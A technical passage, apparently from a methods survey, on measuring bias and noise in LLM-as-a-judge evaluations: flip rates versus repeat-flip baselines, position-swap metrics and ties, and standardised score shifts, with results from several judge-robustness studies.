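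$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q - 2p(1-p) = (p-q)(2p-1).$$

The first factor is the effect of the cue. The second depends only on how firm the judge's verdict was without the cue. If the judge never chose the cued response without the cue ($p = 0$), the excess equals $q$, the full effect. With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.45$, the excess is 36 points, a little below the true change of 40.

The second factor is zero when the judge is evenly split on the original prompt, with $p = 0.5$. Suppose a fake majority then moves it to $q = 0.9$. Two original verdicts differ half of the time, and so do an original and a perturbed verdict, because a coin toss matches any other verdict half of the time, whatever $q$ is. The excess is therefore zero even though the cue moved the judge by 40 percentage points.

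The excess is negative when a cue strengthens a mild preference. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.9$, the flip rate is 34% and the repeat flip rate is 42%, so the excess is −8 points. The cue has shifted the judge's preference, but the excess is below zero because the cue has also made the judge more consistent.

Since $2p-1$ lies between −1 and 1, an item's expected excess can't be larger than the change in its probability. Lukassen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that the cue and chance can each reverse a verdict, so that a verdict reversed by both ends up where it started. If a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and a cue reverses 20 of 100, chance turns about 2 of the 20 back and reverses about 8 of the other 80. That makes about 26 changes, which is an excess of 16 over the 10 from chance alone, even though the cue reversed 20.

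Under this model, dividing the excess by $2\,\text{CR} - 1$, here 0.8, would recover the 20. Lukassen and colleagues decided against this correction because it requires the cue and chance to act independently, which they doubt, and because it magnifies the sampling error of the noisiest judges. They estimate that the uncorrected excess is about 18% too low for the least consistent judges and almost exact for most typed decision models.

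The 18% is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the items. If the cue mostly changes verdicts on close calls, its effect is concentrated where $2p-1$ is small. Results from the typed decision models suggest that this is common. In most tests, they changed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, and only 3% of those above 0.9. Such flips still count in full for a typed decision model, because it returns the same answer every time, even when its stated probability is close to a half. A language-model judge that answers at random on the same items would show an excess near zero.

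The excess can also look too large, because some cues may only make the judge's verdicts noisier. If half of the items move from $p = 0.95$ to 0.8 and the other half from 0.05 to 0.2, the excess is 13.5 points and the net shift is zero. Whether this counts as bias depends partly on the definition, but it is not a preference for the cued response. Reports should therefore always give the excess alongside the net shift, which noise does not inflate on average.

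### Judging the perturbed prompt twice

The blind spot at $p = 0.5$ comes from an asymmetry. The excess allows for the noise in the original verdicts and ignores the noise in the perturbed ones. Sending the perturbed prompt twice as well makes it possible to subtract the average of the two repeat flip rates:

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\bigr] = (p-q)^2.$$

The expected value is never negative, and it is zero for an item only if the cue leaves that item's probability unchanged. The results for the three cases above are as follows.

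| | $p$ | $q$ | Flip rate | Repeat flip rate, original | Repeat flip rate, perturbed | Excess | Two-repeat value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm verdict weakened | 0.05 | 0.45 | 45.5% | 9.5% | 49.5% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Close call decided | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 18% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Mild preference strengthened | 0.7 | 0.9 | 34% | 42% | 18% | −0.08 | 0.04 |

The first two cases now get the same value, as they should, since the cue moved both by 40 points. Two verdicts on each prompt also give four ways to pair an original verdict with a perturbed one, and averaging over all four reduces the sampling error without collecting more verdicts.

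The price is the square. If a cue moves every item from 0.05 to 0.15, the excess is 9 points and the two-repeat value is only 1 point, which would be much harder to tell from zero. For a judge with firm verdicts and a weak cue, the simple excess is the better detector. The two-repeat value is more useful for noisy judges, and for checking whether an excess of zero hides an effect on close calls. (For a judge without any noise the two are the same, because $p$ and $q$ are then 0 or 1.)

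Averaged over the items, $(q-p)^2$ equals the square of the average shift plus the variance of the shifts, so it also reflects how much the effect varies between items. Suppose the invented judge sees the version with the citation a second time and changes 30 of its 400 verdicts, or 7.5%. The average of the two repeat flip rates is then 6.75%, and the two-repeat value is 14% − 6.75% = 7.25%. If the citation had moved every item by the same 8 points, the value would have been about 0.6%. So the citation must have reversed the judge's verdict on a small share of the items and left most of the others unchanged.

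### What the re-run of CALM found

Lukassen and colleagues sent CALM's perturbed prompts to eight typed decision models, five language models from 2026, and two older judges that providers still serve, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They sent each original prompt twice. They also added to the better response some cues that CALM had added only to the worse one. The table shows the lowest and highest excess in each group, in percentage points.

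| Cue | Typed decision models | Judges of 2026 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 24 to 39 | 29 to 38 | 30 | 17 |
| Fake citation on the better response | 8 to 38 | 26 to 35 | 14 | 7 |
| Fake citation on the worse response | 8 to 18 | 9 to 32 | 12 | 13 |
| Claimed majority | 3 to 27 | 1 to 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Swapped order | 8 to 24 | 1 to 6 | 21 | 37 |
| Real model names | 2 to 21 | 1 to 6 | 6 | 10 |
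| Padding on the better response | 2 to 14 | 10 to 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Padding on the worse response | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 1 to 6 | 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Identity note | 2 to 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 |

Judges have improved most clearly in their sensitivity to response order. Swapping the responses had an excess of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the 2026 judges. The newer judges are no better with emotional tone or fake citations, and padding the better response affects them more than it affected the older ones. Typed decision models are again sensitive to order. Several also follow a claimed majority, and the underlying language model can't be the only cause. Qwen3.8-27B has an excess of 6 points in that test, whereas Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed decision models built from it, have 26 and 27.

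The excess has no sign, so it does not show whether a bias helps or hurts a response. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o have almost the same excess when a citation to invented sources is added to the worse response. But the citation raised the share of verdicts for that response by 12 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 13 with GPT-4o.

One of CALM's tests replaces the reasoning in the better response with nonsense, so the judge should change its verdict. The bias is therefore the share of verdicts that stay the same, and the excess over chance becomes $\text{RR} - (1 - \text{CR})$. This excess was 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2% to 10% for the judges of 2026.

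Subtracting the noise reverses the comparison between the two kinds of judge. The median typed decision model has a higher robustness rate than the median language-model judge of 2026 in eight of the eleven tests where the verdict should not change. Measured by the excess over noise, it does better in only three: emotional tone, citations on the better response, and padding on the better response. The typed decision models seem robust in the other five largely because they rarely change a verdict by chance. For example, when the responses swapped places, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts and Jev, a typed decision model, changed 10%. But most of Haiku's changes were noise, so its excess was 6 points, compared with 8 for Jev.

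Some of the reversals are narrow, though, and the excess understates the bias of noisy judges, which slightly skews the comparison between the two groups. For citations on the worse response, the median excess is 15 points for the typed decision models and 12 for the judges of 2026. Dividing by $2\,\text{CR} - 1$ raises the second figure to about 15 as well. The large gaps for order and the claimed majority would remain after any such adjustment.

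Noise can also hide a bias. Solar Decide has the fewest clear biases of the eight typed decision models, but Lukassen and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign of robustness. Its answers waver, which makes the estimates so imprecise that seven of its twelve tests remain undecided.

The re-run roughly matches CALM on order changes but not on identity notes. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, CALM's published rates imply an excess of 34 points when the order changes, compared with 37 in the re-run. For identity notes, they imply 23 points, compared with 4 in the re-run. It is hard to tell what caused the disagreement because the studies differ in temperature, response order and perhaps which response the note described (Ye and colleagues do not specify this).

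### Choosing what to subtract

Identical repeats account only for verdict changes that occur when the prompt stays the same. Any edit, even a harmless one, might also change a few verdicts. To control for this, Lukassen and colleagues added a seventh note to their six identity notes. The six name groups that face discrimination, in the form "Assistant A identifies as Black", and the seventh says "Software engineer" instead. On the open-ended questions, Kev, a small typed decision model, gave the same verdicts every time the prompt was repeated, but the software engineer note changed 5% of them. If identical repeats were the only baseline, almost any added sentence would count as a bias of this judge.

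The median typed decision model had an excess of 3 points for the identity notes and 4 for the neutral note, so the notes seem to matter because they add text, whatever group they name. One model, Kev, however, had an excess of 9 points for the identity notes and 5 for the neutral note, so the added text may not fully explain its excess for the identity notes.

Subtracting the neutral edit's flip rate instead of the repeat flip rate is easy to justify with the same algebra. If $n$ is the probability of choosing the named response after the neutral edit, the expected difference is

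$$(p-q)(2p-1) - (p-n)(2p-1) = (n-q)(2p-1).$$

Subtracting the neutral note's flip rate from the identity note's isolates the difference between the two edits, though it can still miss effects on close calls. It needs no identical repeats, because the noise in the original verdicts cancels out. But equal flip rates do not prove that the edits have equal effects. If the neutral note changed the verdict on five items and the identity note changed it on five others, the difference would be zero. Comparing the verdicts from the two edited prompts item by item would catch this.

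A neutral edit must also avoid giving the judge any cue that could affect its verdict. CALM's open-ended questions include programming tasks, where a judge might reasonably expect more of a software engineer. If so, mentioning that occupation in the control provides such a cue and makes the identity notes look more harmless than they are.

A cue's effect can also be compared with the effect of rephrasing the judge's instructions, to test whether the cue changes more verdicts than an equally good wording of the task would. Yagubyan gave both judges a second prompt for ten of the questions, with 20 trials for each wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because the second prompt also told the judge to work step by step, and the majority of 20 trials can change by chance when the verdict is close. Repeating the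 first prompt for another 20 trials would have shown how often chance alone changes the majority.

Layout alone can also change verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues sent each typed decision model the same text with its fields arranged differently. Clef Flash's verdicts never changed on identical repeats, but 9.4% of them changed with the layout. Each model's average excess moved by at most 4.1 points between layouts, so the bias estimates depended less on layout than the individual verdicts did.

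The cue that biases a judge can be the wording itself. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. They rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy in six respects, such as its scope and the burden of proof. They then measured each judge's noise with three identical runs at temperature zero and subtracted it.

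| Judge | Repeat flip rate (%) | Excess for equivalent rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 |

Adding the columns back together gives raw flip rates of about 8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes are noise, but the raw rates make it look twice as sensitive to wording as Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge that ignores the policy could also have an excess near zero, so Weng and colleagues added a test in which the verdict should change. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe.

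Three runs are few, but using six changed the repeat flip rates by at most 0.4 percentage points and the excess by at most 0.8.

Weng and colleagues appear to compare the verdict on each rewrite with the *majority* of the original runs, while their repeat flip rate compares single runs with each other. A majority is steadier than a single verdict, so the two rates are not directly comparable. For an item with $p = 0.9$, two single verdicts differ 18% of the time, but a single verdict differs from the majority of three others only 12% of the time, so a rewrite with no effect would have an excess of about −6 points. The published values may therefore be too low, especially for the noisier judges, and GPT-5.6 Sol's −0.8 could conceal a small real effect. More runs would not remove this mismatch, but comparing the rewrite with each original run separately and averaging the results would.

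Each subgroup also needs its own baseline, measured by repeating identical prompts. Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if an equivalent rewrite changes the verdict on a case that human annotators found clear. They report that 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips were unreasonable and conclude that even a frontier model fails the test. But that is a share of all flips, including those that an identical repeat would have produced. If a judge's overall flip rate is slightly lower for rewrites than for identical repeats, most of its "unreasonable" flips could be noise. Determining whether they are requires the repeat flip rate for the clear cases.

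## Swapping the order of two answers

Unlike the other cues, such as a fake citation, response order cannot be left out of a prompt, because one of the two responses has to come first. The usual test therefore shows the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and compares the two verdicts.

### The four outcomes

Call the responses A and B, and suppose that the judge has to pick one of them.

| Winner with A first | Winner with B first | Meaning | Symbol |
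|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A wins twice | AA |
| B | B | B wins twice | BB |
| A | B | the first-placed response wins twice | FF |
| B | A | the second-placed response wins twice | SS |

Each symbol also stands for the share of pairs with that outcome, so the four shares add up to 1. *Swap consistency* is the share of pairs in which the same response wins both times, AA + BB. The remainder, FF + SS, is the flip rate for a change of order. The difference FF − SS is the net shift with first place as the cue. It is positive if the judge favours the first place and negative if it favours the second.

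Some studies report the *first-place win rate*, which is the share of all verdicts that go to whichever response came first. A consistent pair contributes one such verdict out of two, an FF pair contributes two, and an SS pair none. The rate is therefore

$$\frac{AA + BB}{2} + FF = \frac{1 - FF - SS}{2} + FF = 0.5 + \frac{FF - SS}{2}.$$

A judge with FF = SS = 0.2 contradicts itself on 40% of pairs but has no net position bias, because its first-place win rate is exactly 50%. However, a judge with net position bias must contradict itself on some pairs. For example, a first-place win rate of 60% requires FF to exceed SS by 20 percentage points, so the judge must contradict itself on at least 20% of pairs.

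### How noise affects FF and SS

For one pair, let $p$ be the probability that the judge chooses A when A comes first, and $r$ the probability when A comes second. If the two calls are independent draws, the expected values are

$$FF = p(1-r), \qquad SS = (1-p)r, \qquad FF - SS = p - r.$$

If order has no effect, then $p = r$, and FF and SS both equal $p(1-p)$. Their sum is $2p(1-p)$, the repeat flip rate. A judge can therefore look inconsistent in a swap test just because it is noisy. The noise cancels in the difference, which estimates how much a response gains on average by moving from second place to first. (The paired tests discussed later show whether an observed difference exceeds chance.)

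An average of zero can hide position effects in opposite directions. The judge with FF = SS = 0.2 might choose at random on 80% of pairs and consistently prefer the same response on the rest, regardless of order. Or it might never change its verdict when a prompt is repeated, but always pick the response shown first on 20% of pairs and the one shown second on another 20%. Repeating identical prompts would distinguish the two cases, because the judge would change 40% of its verdicts in the first and none in the second. A swap test should therefore report FF, SS and the repeat flip rate.

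### The published metrics

Zheng and colleagues reported how often each judge was consistent and how often it favoured each position. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice and asked judges to compare the two answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs, favoured the first position on 30% and favoured the second on 5%. Claude-v1 favoured the first position on 75% and never favoured the second. But when the assistants were renamed in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first position on only 11% and the second on 29%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". In most prompts each position always has the same name, so a swap test measures the effects of name and position together.

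Wang, Li and colleagues introduced the *conflict rate* in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2023). *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines it as the percentage of pairs on which the verdicts disagree after the swap, or FF + SS.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) proposed a set of three metrics in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a different paper from Soumik's. *Position consistency* is swap consistency. *Repetition stability* is the share of repeated verdicts that match the most common one, averaged over prompts. *Preference fairness* runs from −1, if the first place always wins, to 1, if the second always does. Its formula looks complicated. With $n_F$ and $n_S$ as the numbers of FF and SS pairs, the unscaled score is

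$$n_S \cdot \frac{n_S}{n_S+n_F} - n_F \cdot \frac{n_F}{n_S+n_F} = \frac{n_S^2 - n_F^2}{n_S + n_F} = n_S - n_F.$$

Rescaling the score to the range from −1 to 1 gives SS − FF, the difference between the two counts after each is divided by the number of pairs. Shi and colleagues nevertheless present the score as an improvement on dividing the counts this way.

This makes it possible to recover FF and SS from their results. It is also possible to recover the repeat flip rate, because they ran each prompt three times and allowed only two options on MT-Bench. Any disagreement is then a two-to-one split, which lowers the prompt's stability by a third and means that two of the three pairs of runs disagree. The repeat flip rate is therefore twice the amount by which stability falls below its maximum.

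| Judge on MT-Bench | Position consistency | Preference fairness | FF (%) | SS (%) | Repeat flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.06 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.70 | 0.22 | 4 | 26 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 12.5 | 30.5 | 22 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are equally consistent, but only Opus has a strong preference for one position. Noise does not explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's 30% flip rate either. Subtracting its repeat flip rate leaves 22 points, which estimates the average of $(p-r)^2$. If every effect had pointed the same way, that average could not have exceeded the net effect of 6 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo must have favoured the first place on some pairs and the second on others. (The estimate is rough, because the repeats covered only a sample of the pairs.)

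Shi and colleagues conclude from stability values above 0.85 that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. This is right for most of the judges in the table, but 0.85 is a low threshold because it corresponds to a repeat flip rate of 30%, and a judge choosing at random would score 0.75. For Claude 3 Haiku, noise accounts for about half of the flips.

The direction of a model's bias can change from one test to another. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second position on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench, a set of software tasks. The survey cites ChatGPT as an example of a judge that prefers the second position, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured the first on 50% of pairs and the second on 1%.

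### A position parameter

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, put the position effect into a statistical model. Each pair has a preference $\theta$, which is positive if A is better, and each judge has a position bias $\beta$, which is positive if the judge favours the first place. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \ \text{ with A first}, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta \ \text{ with B first}.$$

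Adding the two equations removes $\beta$ and subtracting them removes $\theta$, so $\beta = (\ell_{AB} - \ell_{BA})/4$. Using only one order gives only the sum $\theta + \beta$, so a good response in first place looks the same as a mediocre one that benefits from its position. In practice, the judges return verdicts rather than probabilities, so estimating $\beta$ requires many pairs.

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to three judges at temperature zero, using pairs of summaries from SummEval, a data set with human ratings.

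| Judge | Estimated $\beta$ | FF pairs | SS pairs | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

For two equally good responses, a $\beta$ of −0.57 means odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the one shown second, and −2.35 means odds of about 110 to 1. These odds indicate how large a difference in quality the position can override, on a scale that depends partly on the statistical model's assumptions about how much preferences vary. They are not the chance that a judge would answer the same prompt differently, since the judges ran at temperature zero.

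The model uses one $\beta$ per judge for all pairs. A judge with strong effects in both directions, like GPT-3.5 Turbo, would get a $\beta$ near zero, and the model would treat most of that judge's contradictions as noise.

### Close calls

The same position bias changes more verdicts when the two responses are close in quality. The following figures come from the model above, for a judge with $\beta = 0.57$ and no ties.

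| Chance of choosing A without a position effect | With A first | With A second | FF − SS (points) | Flip rate after the swap | Flip rate from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 24% | 52 | 63% | 50% |
| 88% | 96% | 70% | 26 | 31% | 21% |
| 98% | 99% | 95% | 5 | 6% | 4% |

The judge is the same in every row, but its measured bias varies tenfold. Closely matched answers also increase the noise, so both parts of the flip rate grow.

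Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, included this contrast in a test suite called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six responses each, or 15 pairs per question. In the easy version, the responses come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The share of inconsistent pairs rose from 7% in the easy version to 25% in the hard version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat.

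Feng, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rate combines position bias with randomness, but argue that it reflects the judge's reasoning rather than sampling noise because it barely changed over ten runs of the whole suite. However, a stable average can still be mostly noise. A judge that chose at random on all 9,750 pairs would score close to 50% in every run.

Shi and colleagues also found more consistency where the quality gap between two models was larger. Part of that relationship follows from how they define the gap. They measure it by how far a model's win rate is from 50%, and count every inconsistent pair as a tie, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. A judge that contradicted itself on every pair would make all models look equally good. SAGE avoids this circularity because it defines difficulty by who wrote the responses.

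Tests on different items cannot show whether judges have improved. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 35% of pairs in the test by Zheng and colleagues, and the median judge's verdict on 9% of pairs in a 2026 audit. But the older test used two answers from the same model, which is close to the hardest possible case.

### Why the published figures are hard to compare

In that audit, Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders at temperature zero and measured how far the first-place win rate was from 0.5. The deviation ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.004, GPT-5.4 at 0.083 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. Qwen's deviation corresponds to a gap of 38 percentage points between FF and SS. The smallest values are indistinguishable from zero, since the standard error is about 0.003 even if all 2,391 pairs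 are independent.

Norman and colleagues expected three reasoning models to stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because they had suppressed the models' reasoning to keep the judges comparable.

They recommend checking that the deviation is below 0.10 before calling a highly repeatable judge reliable. The judge with FF = SS = 0.2 would pass this check with a perfect score, even if its contradictions were entirely repeatable. The deviation also has no sign, so it does not show which position the judge favours.

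GPT-4o-mini appears in several of these studies and shows how much the choice of metric and items matters.

| Study | Items | Measure | Result for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | deviation of the first-place win rate from 0.5 | 0.047 |
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | flip rate after the swap | 12.7% |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench | flip rate after the swap | 38.0% |
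| Feng, Wang and colleagues | SAGE, easy | inconsistent pairs | 16.4% |
| Feng, Wang and colleagues | SAGE, hard | inconsistent pairs | 50.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SummEval | $\beta$ | −0.57, towards the second place |
| Yagubyan | 29 questions | questions on which the first place won most trials | 21 of 29 |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. Yagubyan counts a question the same way whether the answer shown first won 26 of its 50 trials or all 50. The flip rate on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, is three times the rate on MT-Bench. The direction of the bias also differs between studies. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first in Yagubyan's experiment and the one shown second on SummEval.

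The choice of denominator can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues report SS pairs as a share of the pairs on which the verdict changed, which gives 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5. By this measure the two judges look about equally biased, although Haiku had nearly three times as many SS pairs.

Haiku's result is also hard to reconcile with the audit, where its deviation was only 0.041. Different prompts may partly explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues told the judges to output a single letter, while the judges in the audit also gave their reasoning. Summaries of the same text may also be closer in quality than answers from different chatbots.

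SAGE's human baseline also needs careful interpretation, because different people judged the two orders of a pair. The graduate students' inconsistency rates, 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones, therefore include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order. Ten of the thirteen language models did worse than the students on the hard pairs, but only six did on the easy ones.

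Metrics that do not count flips avoid some of these problems. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports the mean absolute and mean squared difference between a judge's assessments in the two orders. Asking the judge for a verdict without step-by-step reasoning always lowered the squared difference but sometimes raised the absolute one. Since squaring gives large differences more weight, this suggests that omitting the reasoning led to fewer extreme reversals.

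### Ties

If the judge can also declare a tie, a pair has nine possible outcomes instead of four. Shi and colleagues count two ties as consistent. If the judge declares a tie in one order and picks the first-placed response in the other, they count this as a preference for the first position, with the same weight as a full reversal. SAGE also treats a tie in one order and a win in the other as inconsistent. A study that counted only full reversals would report a lower rate of inconsistency for the same verdicts.

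Let FT and ST be the shares of pairs with one tie and one win, where the winner came first or second respectively. If a tie counts as half a win, the first-place win rate becomes

$$0.5 + \frac{FF - SS}{2} + \frac{FT - ST}{4}.$$

Other ways of counting can create an apparent position bias. For example, if a tie counts as a loss for the first-placed response, a judge that ignores order and declares a tie in 10% of its verdicts has a first-place win rate of 45%. This might explain why two of the audit's figures for Llama 3.3 70B don't match. Its deviation of 0.057 should mean that at least 11.4% of its verdicts change when the answers are swapped, but its reported flip rate is 7.7%. GLM-5 has a smaller mismatch of the same kind. The mismatches could also arise because the two figures come from separate runs.

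Allowing ties also raises the inconsistency that noise can produce. With two options, noise alone can make at most half of the pairs inconsistent, but with three equally likely options the figure is two thirds. In a preliminary check for SAGE on 1,120 pairs, the inconsistency rates were 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Only Llama's rate is too high for noise alone to explain. The other two rates don't show how much of the inconsistency is due to position, although Feng, Wang and colleagues present all three as evidence of position bias.

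Without a tie option, a judge that finds no difference between two responses still has to pick one, and it may do so by position. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices are not enough to infer how often the judge would have called a tie, because any share of ties is compatible with the same choices. But when ties are allowed, a judge that answers "tie" to everything is perfectly consistent and useless. CoBBLEr's experiment with a tie option came close to this outcome.

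### What averaging over both orders achieves

Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies for position bias. The conservative one is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the same response wins both times, and a tie otherwise. The other is to assign positions at random, which needs only one call per pair but relies on a large number of pairs to balance the orders.

If the judge has to pick a winner and a tie counts as half a win, the conservative rule, which declares a tie when the two verdicts disagree, gives the same win rate as averaging the verdicts. A's win rate is AA + (FF + SS)/2 under both methods, where AA is the share of pairs in which A wins in both orders, and FF and SS are the shares in which the judge picks the first or the second answer both times. Neither answer gains from its position, because each is shown first once. Randomly choosing one order for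 each pair gives the same win rate on average, but with more sampling error.

Swapping the order does not remove random noise from a judge's choices. If a judge chooses the better response 70% of the time in either order, and its two choices are independent, it picks the better response twice on 49% of pairs, contradicts itself on 42%, and picks the worse response twice on 9%. Agreement between the two orders therefore does not guarantee a firm preference, and many of the ties declared when the orders disagree result from chance.

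Averaging also cannot recover the information lost to position bias. Every FF or SS pair counts as half a win for each response, whatever their quality. In the model used by Zhang and colleagues, if a judge without position bias would choose A 88% of the time, a judge with a bias as strong as Claude Haiku 4.5's would choose A only 53% of the time, averaged over both orders. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 38 points to 3, which makes it much harder to detect.

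This loss can change a ranking, because a strong position bias hides small advantages more than large ones. In a made-up example, a judge compares two models with the same baseline. Model X is slightly better than the baseline on every question and would win 88% of the time without position bias. Model Y is far better on 60% of questions and equal on the rest, and would win 80%. With Haiku's bias, averaging both orders gives X a win rate of 53% and Y a win rate of 74%.

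## Measuring shifts in scores and probabilities

A flip rate counts a change only if it is large enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose a judge gives two responses 8 and 5 points out of 10, and padding raises the weaker one to 7. The stronger response still wins, so the verdict doesn't flip, even though the padding has closed two thirds of the gap. A judge that grades one response at a time gives no verdict that could flip. In both cases, the change in score is more informative than the flip rate.

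### Raw and standardised shifts

Let $s_i$ be the score of response $i$ in its original form, $\hat{s}_i$ its score with the cue, and $d_i = \hat{s}_i - s_i$ the difference. The *mean paired shift* is the average difference over $n$ responses:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

The average score difference is in points on the judge's scale and is positive if the cue raises scores. Judge noise affects each difference but tends to cancel in the average, as it does in the net shift of verdicts.

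To say whether a shift is large, researchers often divide it by a standard deviation. There are two candidates, and they answer different questions:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar{d}}{\text{SD of the differences}}, \qquad \frac{\bar{d}}{\text{SD of the scores}}.$$

The first compares the shift with how much the differences vary across items, and the second with how much scores vary across responses.

In an invented example, a cue raises scores by 0.30 points on average. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, and the differences between scores with and without the cue have a standard deviation of 1.2. Dividing the average increase by the standard deviation of the differences gives $d_z = 0.30/1.2 = 0.25$, while dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives $0.30/2.0 = 0.15$.

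Judge noise accounts for 0.81 of the variance of 1.44. If the cue does not change the noise, an experimenter can estimate this part by scoring the original responses twice and taking the variance of the differences between the two rounds. The remaining 0.63 comes from real variation in the cue's effect. Averaging four scores per condition cuts the noise part to a quarter, so the variance falls to $0.63 + 0.81/4 \approx 0.83$.

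| Scores averaged per condition | Raw shift | Variance of the differences | $d_z$ | Shift / SD of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The judge and the cue are the same in every row, but $d_z$ rises by half. $d_z$ is useful for planning because it determines how easily a paired test will detect the shift, but it depends on the experiment as much as on the judge. A report should therefore give the raw shift along with the noise, which here is about 0.64 points for a single score ($\sqrt{0.81/2}$).

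Separating the two parts of the variance shows that the cue's effect has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.63} \approx 0.79$ points across responses. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, the cue lowers the score of about 35% of responses, even though it raises scores on average.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives a result that barely changes with the number of repeats but depends on how much scores vary across the items. On a set of similar responses whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same shift of 0.30 points would be 0.6 standard deviations.

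Raw points are not perfectly comparable either, because judges use the same scale differently. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. This also shows why correlation is a poor measure of bias. A cue that made a judge add the same number of points to every response would not affect the correlation.

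### How much of a score is noise

The usual statistic for the noise in scores is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that comes from differences between the responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if repeated scores of the same response never differ and 0 if all the variation is noise. Yagubyan computed a version called ICC(2,1) from 50 scores per response and judge, on a scale from 1 to 10. This version treats each round of scoring as a separate rater, so a round with higher scores overall would also count as error. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise made up 42% and 23% of the variance.

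Yagubyan also reports that within-judge noise accounts for 44.7% of the variance across both judges, and describes this as consistent with the intraclass correlations. But a pooled share should lie between the two judges' individual shares, and 44.7% is above both. The figure may be too high because the pooled calculation groups scores only by question. Differences between the two judges, and between the two responses to a question, would then also count as noise.

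The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, from which Yagubyan derives a 95% margin of 1.2 points for a single score. The margin for the difference between two single scores is about 1.7 points, so if a response gets 8 without a citation and 9 with one, the difference is not evidence of bias.

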